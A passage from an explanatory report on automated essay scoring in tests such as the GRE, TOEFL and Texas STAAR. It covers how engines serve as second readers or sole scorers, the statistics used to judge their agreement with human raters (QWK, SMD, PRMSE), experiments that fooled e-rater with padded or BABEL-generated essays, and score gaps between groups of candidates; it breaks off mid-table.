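An engine can also act as a second reader whose score counts. The testing company combines the human and machine scores and calls in another person if they are too far apart. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and the human gives it a 4 but the engine gives it a 5. The candidate gets 4.5 if the two scores have equal weight, and about 4.7 if the engine's score has two-thirds of the weight, as in one of Zhang's examples. The human reader protects against large errors, because a large gap triggers another reading, but small errors still affect the final score. An engine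 that gave one group of candidates half a point too little on every essay might never trigger a review, and the company would find the problem only by comparing the groups' scores.

In the next role, the engine is the main scorer, and humans score only a sample of answers or those on which the engine has low confidence. When no human sees an answer, any error the engine makes now passes in full into the candidate's score. Suppose an engine gives the wrong score to 1,000 of 100,000 essays and humans rescore a random 5%. They will find about 50 of the mistakes, and the other 950 or so candidates will receive wrong scores. The sample is still valuable because 50 mistakes are enough to estimate roughly how often the engine is wrong. Sending low-confidence answers to humans corrects more of the doubtful cases, but it does not catch answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

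Finally, an engine can score alone. Only the candidate, or perhaps a university that notices something odd, can then question an individual score before someone acts on it. This hardly matters for a practice test such as ETS's TOEFL practice service, where e-rater was the only essay scorer and candidates mainly wanted to get used to the format. Zhang also counts ACCUPLACER, which colleges use to place new students in courses, as a low-stakes test that an engine could score alone. But the stakes may not be low for a capable student who spends a term in a remedial class because of a wrong score.

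Some schools are trying a different arrangement, in which the machine proposes a score and a teacher then reviews it. Jung (2026), in *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan*, reports that 66 South Korean schools used such a tool, Chaeum AI, in 2025 and that more than 130 were testing it in 2026. The teacher can catch any error, but must be willing to overrule a score already on the screen. A GRE reader who scores independently of e-rater is not tempted to accept the machine's score in this way.

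### How the main tests use engines in 2026

The GMAT, the business-school admissions test, was the first large high-stakes test to use an engine in live scoring. From 1999, e-rater replaced one of the test's two human readers, and another person settled large disagreements. The test later switched to another engine, IntelliMetric. According to College Simplified, an admissions-advice site, the current GMAT has no essay.

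By 2013, ETS was using e-rater to check human readers' scores on the GRE and to contribute to the essay score on the TOEFL. On 1 August 2019, the TOEFL speaking section switched from two human raters to one human and an engine called SpeechRater, according to the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources.

ETS moved the TOEFL up another stage when it introduced a new version of the test on 21 January 2026. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) states that its AI engine will score the speaking and writing answers, while humans will provide the scores used to train it and will oversee the results. Manna and colleagues add that human raters step in when the engine's confidence is low and regularly review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, but they do not make clear whether the engine counts as a rater.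 They give no figure for the share of answers that a human sees. The most natural reading is that the engine is now the main scorer.

The GRE has moved less. College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored* (2026), a guide from July, still lists both human review and e-rater.

Two newer language tests used machine scoring from the start instead of introducing it by stages. Pearson launched PTE Academic in 2009 with engines scoring every answer, and Duolingo built its English test around machine scoring in the 2010s. Pearson moved slightly back towards human scoring in 2025, when it brought human reviewers into some open-ended tasks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* that speakers at a Pearson admissions summit in November 2026 advised universities to ask why a test uses AI and to keep people accountable for decisions.

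| Test | Engine's first role | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GMAT | Second reader, 1999 | No essay |
| GRE | Check on a human, by 2013 | Human and engine |
| TOEFL writing | Second reader, by 2013 | Engine, with some human scoring |
| TOEFL speaking | Second reader, 2019 | Engine, with some human scoring |
| PTE Academic | Sole scorer, 2009 | Engine, with human review of some tasks |
| Duolingo English Test | Sole scorer, 2010s | Engine |

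American states have been less consistent. Williamson writes that Pennsylvania had committed to IntelliMetric by 2003, reportedly for its compulsory state tests. Texas began using a scoring engine in December 2023, and humans review a quarter of the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises a Texas Tribune report.

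### The 2012 Hewlett competition

The best-known evidence that engines could replace human readers on state tests came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. One part was an open contest for programmers. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* gives the prize money as $100,000. The other part was a trial of nine existing engines. Education Week (2012) lists ETS, Pearson, Vantage Learning and Carnegie Mellon University among their developers.

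Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner analysed the trial. Six states had supplied 22,029 human-scored answers to eight prompts. The developers trained their engines on 60% of them, and the results came from a held-out test set of 4,343 answers, with 304 to 601 per prompt. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human scores, and a university press release announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

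The figures below come from *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), a reprint of a 2013 critique by Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score twice. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most. Readers gave each answer to prompt 2 two scores, one for ideas and style and one for grammar and spelling.

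| Prompt | Exact: two readers | Exact: median engine | QWK: two readers | QWK: median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
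| 8 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The two readers had higher exact agreement than the median engine on seven of the nine scores, but the median engine had higher QWK on five, so the same data could support either as the better scorer, depending on the measure.

Perelman's main objection is that the readers' columns and the engines' columns measure different things. Shermis and Hamner compared the readers with each other, but they compared the engines with the official score, which the state had derived from the readers' scores. For prompts 3 to 6, the official score was the higher of the two whenever the readers differed. If one reader gives an answer a 3 and the other a 4, the official score is 4, and an engine that predicts a 4 agrees with it perfectly even though the readers disagreed with each other. The engines had trained on these official scores, so they could learn to score high.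 On prompt 5, the readers' averages were 2.31 and 2.35, the official average was 2.51, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

This objection is right, and it applies in a milder form to prompts 1, 7 and 8. There the official score combined both readers' scores, which evens out some of their quirks and gives an engine a steadier target than a single reader has. The objection does not explain the whole result, since the readers still did better than the engines on prompts 3 and 4, where the rule favoured the engines.

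Only prompt 2 allows a fair comparison between the engines and a human reader, because the official score was the first reader's and the second reader and the engines were both measured against it. On ideas and style, the second reader matched it exactly 76% of the time and the engines between 55% and 70%. The second reader also did better than every engine on grammar and spelling. This is one prompt out of eight, but its essays are ordinary argumentative ones, the kind people have in mind when they ask whether a machine can grade writing.

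Perelman also questioned whether the trial tested essay scoring. On five of the eight prompts, the average answer had between 99 and 173 words, and readers scored answers to four of those five for understanding of a text rather than for writing. One prompt asked students what had stopped airships from docking at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable obstacles. Perelman thought he could write a program that scored those answers well by counting key words, even though he had last taken a programming class in 1967. The researchers had also removed all the paragraph breaks, so the engines could not use them to judge how a longer essay was organised.

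His statistical complaint is harder to assess. Nine engines, nine scores and five measures produce 405 results, some of which will look impressive by chance, and Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests. This is a good reason to ignore a single engine's best result, but a weaker objection to the median of the nine engines. The lack of tests also makes some of the readers' narrower leads over the engines uncertain.

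Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that the criticisms mostly didn't add up and that his critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, because he had agreed not to as a condition of testing the vendors' software. He added that others could extend the work and that some of the data were already online. His reply does not address the unequal comparison, and his concession weakens his defence further, because companies with engines to sell had restricted how a researcher could analyse them. Perelman points out that the original paper did not disclose the restriction.

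*Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a later report opposing machine scoring of Australia's national school tests, cites a 2016 analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang as refuting the claim that the engines in the Hewlett trial had matched human reliability. Bennett and Zhang worked for ETS, which had entered an engine in the trial, so they had no obvious interest in that conclusion. The trial is reasonable evidence that engines can come close to human readers on short answers with predictable content, but poor evidence that the engines equalled human readers on essays.

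Unequal comparisons continued after 2012. In the 2025 TOEFL manual, the engine's writing scores have a correlation of 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, slightly above the correlation of 0.85 between two individual humans. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step.) If the two humans' scores are equally spread out, the engine's correlation with a single human is about 0.83, which is close to human agreement but below it. On speaking, the engine's correlation was lower than the humans' even with the advantage of the average, at 0.89 against 0.96.

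### How far cost and speed drove adoption

Human scoring is expensive on a large scale. According to Zhang, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and each wrote two essays, for a total of over 1.3 million. Having two people read each essay would take over 2.6 million readings. With an engine as a check, ETS needs only about 1.3 million human readings, plus second readings of disputed essays. Texas officials similarly say that grading by hand would require four to five times the staff. Aull, who reviewed two decades of the debate, thinks low cost is a large part of the reason machine scoring has spread.

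The order of events supports her. The Smarter Balanced states planned in 2010 to have machines score all the writing in their test, two years before the Hewlett trial. By 2013 they had decided that humans would score 40% of the writing section. Jacqueline King, a director of the group, told Inside Higher Ed that the technology had not moved as fast as expected. The states had planned on the savings before they had evidence that machine scoring worked, and they gave up some of those savings because the evidence was poor.

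According to Manna and colleagues, ETS's market research had identified a need for an affordable and convenient test, and the designers of the new TOEFL had to provide automated scoring and a score report within 72 hours from the beginning. They dropped several types of task during early trials because the tasks were difficult to deliver or score. If any were dropped because an engine couldn't score them, the need for fast scoring helped determine what the test measures, as well as how ETS marks it.

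Consistency was another argument for engines. Human readers become stricter or more lenient over a long day, and they let one good quality influence their judgement of the whole essay. An engine applies the same rule to every essay. ETS kept human readers in the GRE, despite their cost, after it had an engine that could score essays by itself. In 2013 Zhang wrote that the technology was not mature enough for an engine to be the only scorer in a high-stakes test. She set three conditions: a reasonably transparent engine, broad evidence of validity early on, and quality control that catches errors before scores go out.

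ETS can claim some progress on all three for the 2026 TOEFL. It has published examples of the features but not their weights, so outsiders cannot reproduce a score. It compared the engine with humans on 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses before the launch, and it monitors scoring in real time. ETS explains in *Trust as a product feature* that its choice of human, machine or combined scoring depends on the stakes, the type of answer and the expectations of the markets a test serves. A university that is content with machine scores therefore makes it easier for a testing company to use fewer human readers.

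Perelman (2016), an opponent of machine scoring, admits in *Perelman Response to Maryland re PARCC machine scoring* that having teachers score state essays would cost more than using machines, but argues that scoring is also some of the best professional training an English teacher can get. A state could therefore count part of the expense as training. It could also save the money by dropping the essay. James (2026) reports in *As scores dip, Michigan law takes effect dropping essay from standardized test* that Michigan stopped requiring high school juniors to take the SAT essay in July 2026. If a state would otherwise have no essay, an imperfect scoring engine may be the better choice, because students who know they will have to write have a reason to practise.

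## Measuring agreement with human raters

In the Hewlett trial, the scorer with the higher exact agreement sometimes had the lower QWK on the same essays. This can happen because QWK, unlike exact agreement, accounts for the size of each error and for how often two raters would agree by chance.

Suppose a reader and an engine each score 100 essays from 1 to 3:

| | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Engine: 3 | Total |
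|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Reader: 2 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 40 |
| Reader: 3 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 43 | 30 | 100 |

The reader and the engine gave identical scores to the 20 + 28 + 22 = 70 essays on the diagonal, so exact agreement is 70%.

Adjacent agreement is the share of essays on which the scores differ by one point, here 27%. Testing companies often add this to exact agreement, for a total of 97%. That total is almost useless on a three-point scale, because an engine that gave every essay a 2 would get 100%.

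The standardized mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine is more severe or more generous than the reader overall:

SMD = (engine's mean − reader's mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing the difference in means by it makes results comparable across tests with different scales. The reader's mean is 2.00, the engine's is 2.03 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.76, so the SMD is about 0.04. That is a tiny difference, but it doesn't measure agreement on individual essays. Randomly reassigning the engine's 100 scores among the essays would leave the SMD unchanged.

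Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreements in the table with those that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

Each essay counts as the square of the gap between its two scores. The 27 one-point gaps count 1 each and the three two-point gaps count 4 each, for a total of 39. The chance total is based on how many essays would fall in each cell if the engine assigned the same scores at random, which is the cell's row total times its column total, divided by 100. For example, 30 × 30 ÷ 100 = 9 essays would get a 1 from the reader and a 3 from the engine, adding 9 × 4 = 36. The total across all cells is 117. QWK is therefore 1 − 39/117, or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

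This engine gives the same score as the human reader on seven essays out of ten, almost never differs by two points, and has nearly the same average score. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is still below the level that testing companies usually require.

### The 2012 criteria

Three researchers at ETS, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed the usual requirements in 2012:

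- QWK between the engine and human readers should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human readers. Specialists call this gap degradation.
- The SMD should be no more than 0.15 in either direction, with a tighter limit, commonly 0.10, for each subgroup of test takers.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the 0.70 minimum in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for. Since 0.70 squared is 0.49, an engine at the minimum accounts for about half of the variation in the human scores, and the rest is error. The idea is sensible, but the choice of one half as the cutoff is arbitrary.

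The degradation limit is for tests on which human readers agree with each other at well above 0.70. If two readers reach 0.90 and the engine reaches 0.72, replacing a reader with the engine makes the scores noticeably worse, even though the engine meets the minimum. The limit on SMD is for differences in severity, which correlation doesn't measure. An engine that marked every essay exactly one point lower than the readers did would still correlate perfectly with them.

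A stricter limit makes sense for subgroups because a shift that affects only candidates with a particular first language changes their position relative to everybody else, while a shift that affects everyone is easy to correct by adding a constant to all the scores. But subgroups are often small, so ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends looking at confidence intervals as well. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the SMD runs from about −0.12 to 0.20, so 100 essays are too few to establish that the engine is within even the looser limit. To reduce the margin of error to 0.05, the company would need about 1,000 essays.

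QWK is also uncertain in a sample of this size. If the engine had given one of the two essays in the table's top right corner a 1 instead of a 3, QWK would have risen to 0.70 and the engine would have passed.

Because of what the scores are used for, automated scoring needs a minimum level of agreement, a comparison with humans and a check on severity, but the exact numbers are largely convention. ETS describes thresholds as checkpoints in a wider decision, says no single threshold suits every test, and advises stricter ones where the stakes are higher or where one essay makes up much of the total score. Other organisations have chosen different numbers. The Texas Education Agency, whose 2024 items all passed, also required exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below human agreement, a rule it took from PARCC. LanguageCert, which sells English tests, set itself a correlation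 above 0.80 and a discrepancy rate below 10%.

An engine's scores can correlate well with human scores and still be bunched too closely around the middle. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the engine's scores and the final human scores for about 2,400 candidates. On the first task, the averages were also close, at 17.65 out of 32 for the engine and 18.10 for the humans, an SMD of about −0.08. But the engine's standard deviation was 5.37, compared with 6.24 for the humans, and its scores ranged from 4 to 28, while theirs ranged from 1 to 32. Engines that minimise squared error commonly narrow the range in this way, because a score near the middle is rarely very wrong. A university that admits only candidates with 29 or more would have admitted none of them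 on the engine's scores.

The 2012 criteria also had a narrower purpose than their later use suggests. According to their abstract, Williamson and colleagues offered the specific guidelines for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. They treated agreement as one of several kinds of evidence, including how well the engine suits the test's purpose and how its scores relate to independent measures. When an engine scores most answers alone, as in Texas, no second reader can offset its errors, so there is a good case for requiring agreement above 0.70.

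### How the human benchmark can mislead

All these criteria use human scores as the standard, so they are less reliable when the human raters score poorly. This affects the degradation rule most. If two readers reach a QWK of only 0.50, an engine can satisfy the rule with 0.40. The 0.70 minimum is supposed to prevent this, but only if the test maker applies it. Texas didn't apply it to short answers, for which it used only the comparisons with human agreement and the SMD. It did apply the minimum to the combined essay scores, for which it had no measure of agreement between human raters.

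Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, measured how much inconsistent human readers can distort an engine's measured agreement with them. They simulated 10,000 answers with known correct scores, 200 readers of varying consistency, and 25 engines. They then compared one good engine, which accounted for 80% of the variation in the correct scores, with the average of two readers. The engine's correlation with that average was 0.86 when the two readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.80, and 0.69 when they correlated at 0.40, although the engine's scores were identical both times. A company that required at least 0.70 would have accepted the engine with the first pair of readers and rejected it with the second because those readers were inconsistent.

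Comparing the engine's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other did not solve the problem. In the same simulation, the engine's agreement was higher by 0.05 to 0.30, and its apparent advantage was largest with the worst readers. When Loukina and colleagues tested different engines against different pairs of readers and ranked the engines by degradation, some nearly perfect engines placed below mediocre ones.

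An engine that agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other can also still have room to improve, though researchers often assume it has none. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows why when the engine's target is the average of two readers, as in parts of the Hewlett trial. The average is a steadier target than either reader's score. In one of Uto's simulations, two readers had a QWK of 0.68 with each other. An engine exactly as accurate as one reader would reach about 0.75 against their average, and a perfect engine about 0.90. A developer who reported 0.75 could truthfully say that the engine had exceeded human agreement, although it was no better than a single reader and far from perfect.

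Uto's formulas also give a fair target. If two equally good readers correlate at *r*, an engine that is as accurate as one of them should correlate with their average at

*r* × √(2 ÷ (1 + *r*))

Two readers' scores on the new TOEFL's writing tasks correlated at 0.85. The target for these tasks is about 0.88, and ETS's engine fell slightly short at 0.86.

QWK also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the engine in the first example scores 100 essays from another school, where most pupils write at about the same level:

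| | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Engine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Reader: 2 | 6 | 62 | 7 | 75 |
| Reader: 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 76 | 13 | 100 |

Exact agreement is again 70%, and the engine again makes 27 one-point errors and three two-point errors. But two raters who both give mostly 2s will often agree by chance, so the expected squared disagreement falls from 117 to 49, and QWK drops from 0.67 to 0.20.

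The lower QWK at the second school correctly shows that the engine can hardly tell the pupils there apart. Giving everyone a 2 would match the reader on 75 essays, which is more than the engine manages. Yet the engine's errors, counted in points, are no worse than at the first school. A developer can therefore raise QWK without improving the engine, by testing it on a group with a wider range of ability. ETS notes that a short scale also tends to lower QWK, while raising exact agreement, and suggests a somewhat lower QWK threshold for questions scored 0 to 1 or 0 to 2.

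Testing the engine only on essays that two readers scored identically can also inflate its agreement, because those essays tend to be the easy ones. Suppose two readers agree on 70 essays out of 100, and the engine matches them on 60 of those. On the other 30, it matches the first reader only 10 times. Its exact agreement with the first reader is 70% on all the essays but 86% on the agreed ones, and in real use it will have to score both kinds. The agreed scores are more likely to be right, since two people gave them independently, but it is better to keep the disputed essays and get a more trustworthy score for them. On short answers in Texas, for example, an expert settles every disagreement between two readers.

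### Predicting the true score

Researchers can use measurement theory to separate the engine's errors from the readers'. The theory assumes that each human score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average an essay would get if every suitably trained reader scored it. Nobody can observe the true score, but if two randomly chosen readers score some of the essays, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in human scores is error.

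The resulting statistic is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It compares the engine with the laziest possible method, which is to give every essay the average score:

PRMSE = 1 − (engine's mean squared error in predicting true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A perfect engine gets 1, and an engine that does no better than giving every response the average score gets 0. The researcher estimates the variance of true scores by multiplying the variance of the human scores by the correlation between two readers. The rest of the variance in human scores is reader error. Subtracting that error from the engine's mean squared error against one reader gives the engine's mean squared error against the true score.

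In the first example, the variance of the reader's scores is 0.60 and the engine's mean squared error against the reader is 39 ÷ 100 = 0.39. The table below gives the PRMSE under two assumptions about the readers.

| | Readers correlate at 0.75 | Readers correlate at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Variance of reader error | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Engine's squared error against true scores | 0.24 | 0.15 |
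| PRMSE | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The engine looks better in the second column because more of the 30 disagreements came from the reader's errors. If the readers really are that inconsistent, an engine that produced this table must have been closer to the true scores. Under the degradation rule, by contrast, the engine would get credit simply because the readers were inconsistent.

An engine's PRMSE also falls if its scores have the wrong average or spread. Pulling this engine's scores towards the mean would raise its PRMSE to 0.59 in the first column and 0.74 in the second, without changing the order of any two candidates. If the test maker will rescale the scores anyway, ETS suggests using the squared correlation between the engine's scores and the true scores, which ignores differences in average and spread. Those differences matter if candidates will see the raw scores or if the test maker will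 average them with a human's.

ETS treats a PRMSE above 0.95 as good enough for nearly any use, including directly replacing a human reader, and one below 0.70 as very limited evidence that the engine measures what the rubric describes. The 0.70 threshold is better justified for PRMSE than for QWK. Test makers often require a correlation of at least 0.70 between two human readers, which implies that one reader's scores share 70% of their variation with the true scores. A minimum PRMSE of 0.70 holds the engine to roughly the same standard.

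One of ETS's case studies shows how the statistics work together. The company built an engine for five new questions, the third and fourth scored 0 to 1 and the others 0 to 2:

| Question | QWK: two readers | QWK: engine and reader | SMD | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
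| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only question 5 meets all the 2012 criteria. On question 1, the readers agreed well with each other but the engine did badly, so the problem was clearly with the engine. ETS excluded that question from reported scores, partly because its wording was also a problem and one racial or ethnic group had an SMD of 0.145. On questions 2 to 4, the engine agreed with readers better than they agreed with each other, but its QWK was still below 0.70. The PRMSE values for these three questions differ a little, with 0.68 and 0.66 close to the minimum and 0.59 further from it. ETS called the results for question 4 less than desirable and found no major concerns with questions 2 and 3.

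That was a lenient judgment by ETS's own standards. Both questions had a PRMSE below 0.70, and the same document warns that engines are nearly always too inaccurate when human QWK is below 0.60, as it was for both. The short scales partly justify the leniency, but it is hard to see how an outsider could have predicted the decision from the published thresholds.

A better way to choose a threshold is to find out what happens to test takers when an engine gets worse. Casabianca and colleagues tried this with an English test for schoolchildren, which places each pupil in one of four levels. They took one question that asked pupils to describe a picture, for which the engine had a PRMSE of 0.99. They then degraded the engine's scores in various ways and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils.

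| Change to the engine's scores | PRMSE | Pupils placed in a different level, full test | Pupils placed in a different level, short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Random error added | 0.46 | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Average shifted | 0.66 | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Spread increased | 0.68 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The last two columns compare each pupil's level with the one they would have received if a human had scored the question. The full test had 32 questions and the short version 16, so one scoring error had a larger effect in the short version. The last two rows have almost the same PRMSE, but on the short test the shift in the average changed the levels of six times as many pupils as the change in spread did. A test maker therefore can't judge the harm from the PRMSE alone. The study covers only one question, and the numbers would differ elsewhere, but any testing company could run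 the same analysis on its own data before setting a minimum.

PRMSE also has practical drawbacks. It requires at least two human scores for some of the essays, and many datasets have only one. In the English test, 568 of the 11,532 pupils had two. Casabianca and colleagues also found a question with a poor PRMSE of 0.25, even though its QWK was 0.86 and its SMD 0.01. A conflict that large is a reason to investigate the data before trusting either statistic. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use PRMSE for generative AI. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports it alongside QWK because QWK treats the human score as correct and counts every difference from it as the AI's error.

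A more basic limitation is that a true score, in this technical sense, is only the average opinion of a group of readers, so its value depends on who they are. An engine could predict even the average opinion of ten hurried novices very well. *Validating Automated Essay Scoring* (Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski, 2015) offered what its subtitle calls a modest refinement of the human "gold standard". One obvious refinement is to give more weight to agreement with experienced readers than with beginners, since readers differ in how well they understand and apply a rubric.

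The method also assumes that readers' errors are random and independent. Averaging more readers removes such errors, and in the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, averaging up to 50 readers gave results close to those from the correct scores. Averaging does not remove errors that readers share. If trained readers as a group overrate long essays, the true score will too, and an engine that rewards length will have a higher PRMSE than one that ignores it.

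## Testing for what agreement misses

All these statistics describe how an engine scores the essays that candidates actually wrote. In ordinary essays, longer ones tend to be better, because students who have plenty to say and write fluently get more written in half an hour. Essays with rarer words also tend to be better, because people who read a lot know more of those words. An engine can therefore agree closely with human readers by measuring length and vocabulary, as long as candidates aren't adding words or choosing rare ones just to raise their scores. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging people by their bookshelves. Someone with three walls of books is probably well read, but could also have bought them by the foot for show.

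To reveal this weakness, a test maker has to find or commission long, weak essays and short, strong ones rather than collect more ordinary essays. It also has to compare the engine with human readers separately for each group of candidates.

### The attempt to stump e-rater

ETS commissioned essays meant to trick e-rater years before it used the engine on the GRE. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They then tried to write some essays that e-rater would score too high and others that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, scored the same essays on the GRE's six-point scale. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler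 and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a summary of the study by its original researchers.

| | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| e-rater wrong in the intended direction | 26 | 10 |
| Wrong by at least 1 point | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong by at least 2 points | 8 | 3 |

The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them, and a candidate would want to raise them. Their most effective trick was repeating paragraphs. Zhang mentions an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times and got the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from the readers. E-rater also didn't penalize rambling or faulty logic if the writer used relevant words and complex sentences.

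The same researchers had tested e-rater on ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, and it came within a point of a human reader 93% of the time. On the trick essays, it did so only about 65% of the time. The readers' agreement with each other fell much less, from 99% to 92%. The trick essays exposed serious weaknesses missed by the earlier agreement test, though 63 essays by well-briefed writers can't show how often a real candidate would trick e-rater.

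ETS then added filters, which it calls advisories, to identify essays that the engine should not score alone. Some compare an essay's vocabulary with the question to detect off-topic answers, and others look for repetition or unusual length. In the GRE, the issue task asks candidates to argue for a view, and the argument task asks them to criticise somebody else's reasoning. When ETS evaluated e-rater for the live test, the filters caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had given a 0. They sent only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays for a second human score. But *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some filters were more consistent than others at identifying essays on which the engine and human readers were likely to differ. A filter for repetition also would not catch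 an essay that rambles in varied and impressive language.

### BABEL and the filter for it

Supporters of machine scoring used to argue that expert writers could fool an engine but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes testing this claim with a computer program, which is less intelligent than any student. He and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built it in 2014, meeting once a week for four weeks. The user enters up to three keywords, and the program produces an essay of grammatical-looking sentences full of long, rare words. One of its sentences is "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

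Perelman submitted the results to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater was the only scorer. To make some essays longer, he generated two on the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. He published the length and score of all 38 essays that received a score:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
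| 896–998 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Although the essays were equally meaningless at every length, none of the shortest scored above 4 and none under 896 words scored a 6. The automatic feedback on top-scoring essays included the phrase "well-focused, well-organized analysis". One essay of 1,071 words got no score because it exceeded the length limit.

ETS's researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and its existing filters flagged none of them. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers still considered the scores much too high.

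They also found out why the filters had missed these essays. On e-rater's measure of sophisticated vocabulary, the values for BABEL essays and real essays did not overlap. The scoring formula adds up the measurements, so it gives credit for rare words even when an essay has more of them than any human would use. The researchers used the same measurements to train a program, called a classifier, to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On another 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 90, according to the detailed results. (The abstract gives 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks.) Human readers had given 89 of those 90 essays a score of 1 or 0, or no score at all.

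The result was perfect largely because BABEL essays are so strange. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to detect, so they tried a more general method, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On three tasks that asked for an opinion, real essays averaged about 0.13 and BABEL essays about 0.095. On a task that asked candidates to compare two sources, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, with considerable overlap. The method worked worst on this task, where ETS most needed it because BABEL essays kept the highest scores there.

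Perelman replied that the filter solved a problem that did not exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an examination hall. Students can still pad their essays and memorise long words, though it is uncertain how much the long words would help. In another ETS experiment, which Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. That is a fair criticism, but the result suggests that memorising a short list of impressive words would usually not raise a student's score.

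### Gaps between groups of candidates

An engine can also misjudge sincere essays if some candidates write differently from the rest. In a 2012 study summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS compared e-rater's GRE scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups, the averages were nearly the same. The main exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers. The gap on the argument task was smaller but in the same direction. African American candidates averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human readers on the argument task. In a companion evaluation, the largest standardized differences were 0.60 for China and 0.18 for African American candidates, against a usual limit of 0.10 for a group.

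A later ETS study, of issue essays from 2009 and 2010, found much the same pattern for China. A positive SMD in this table means that e-rater gave the higher scores:

| Group | Essays | Readers' average | e-rater's average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
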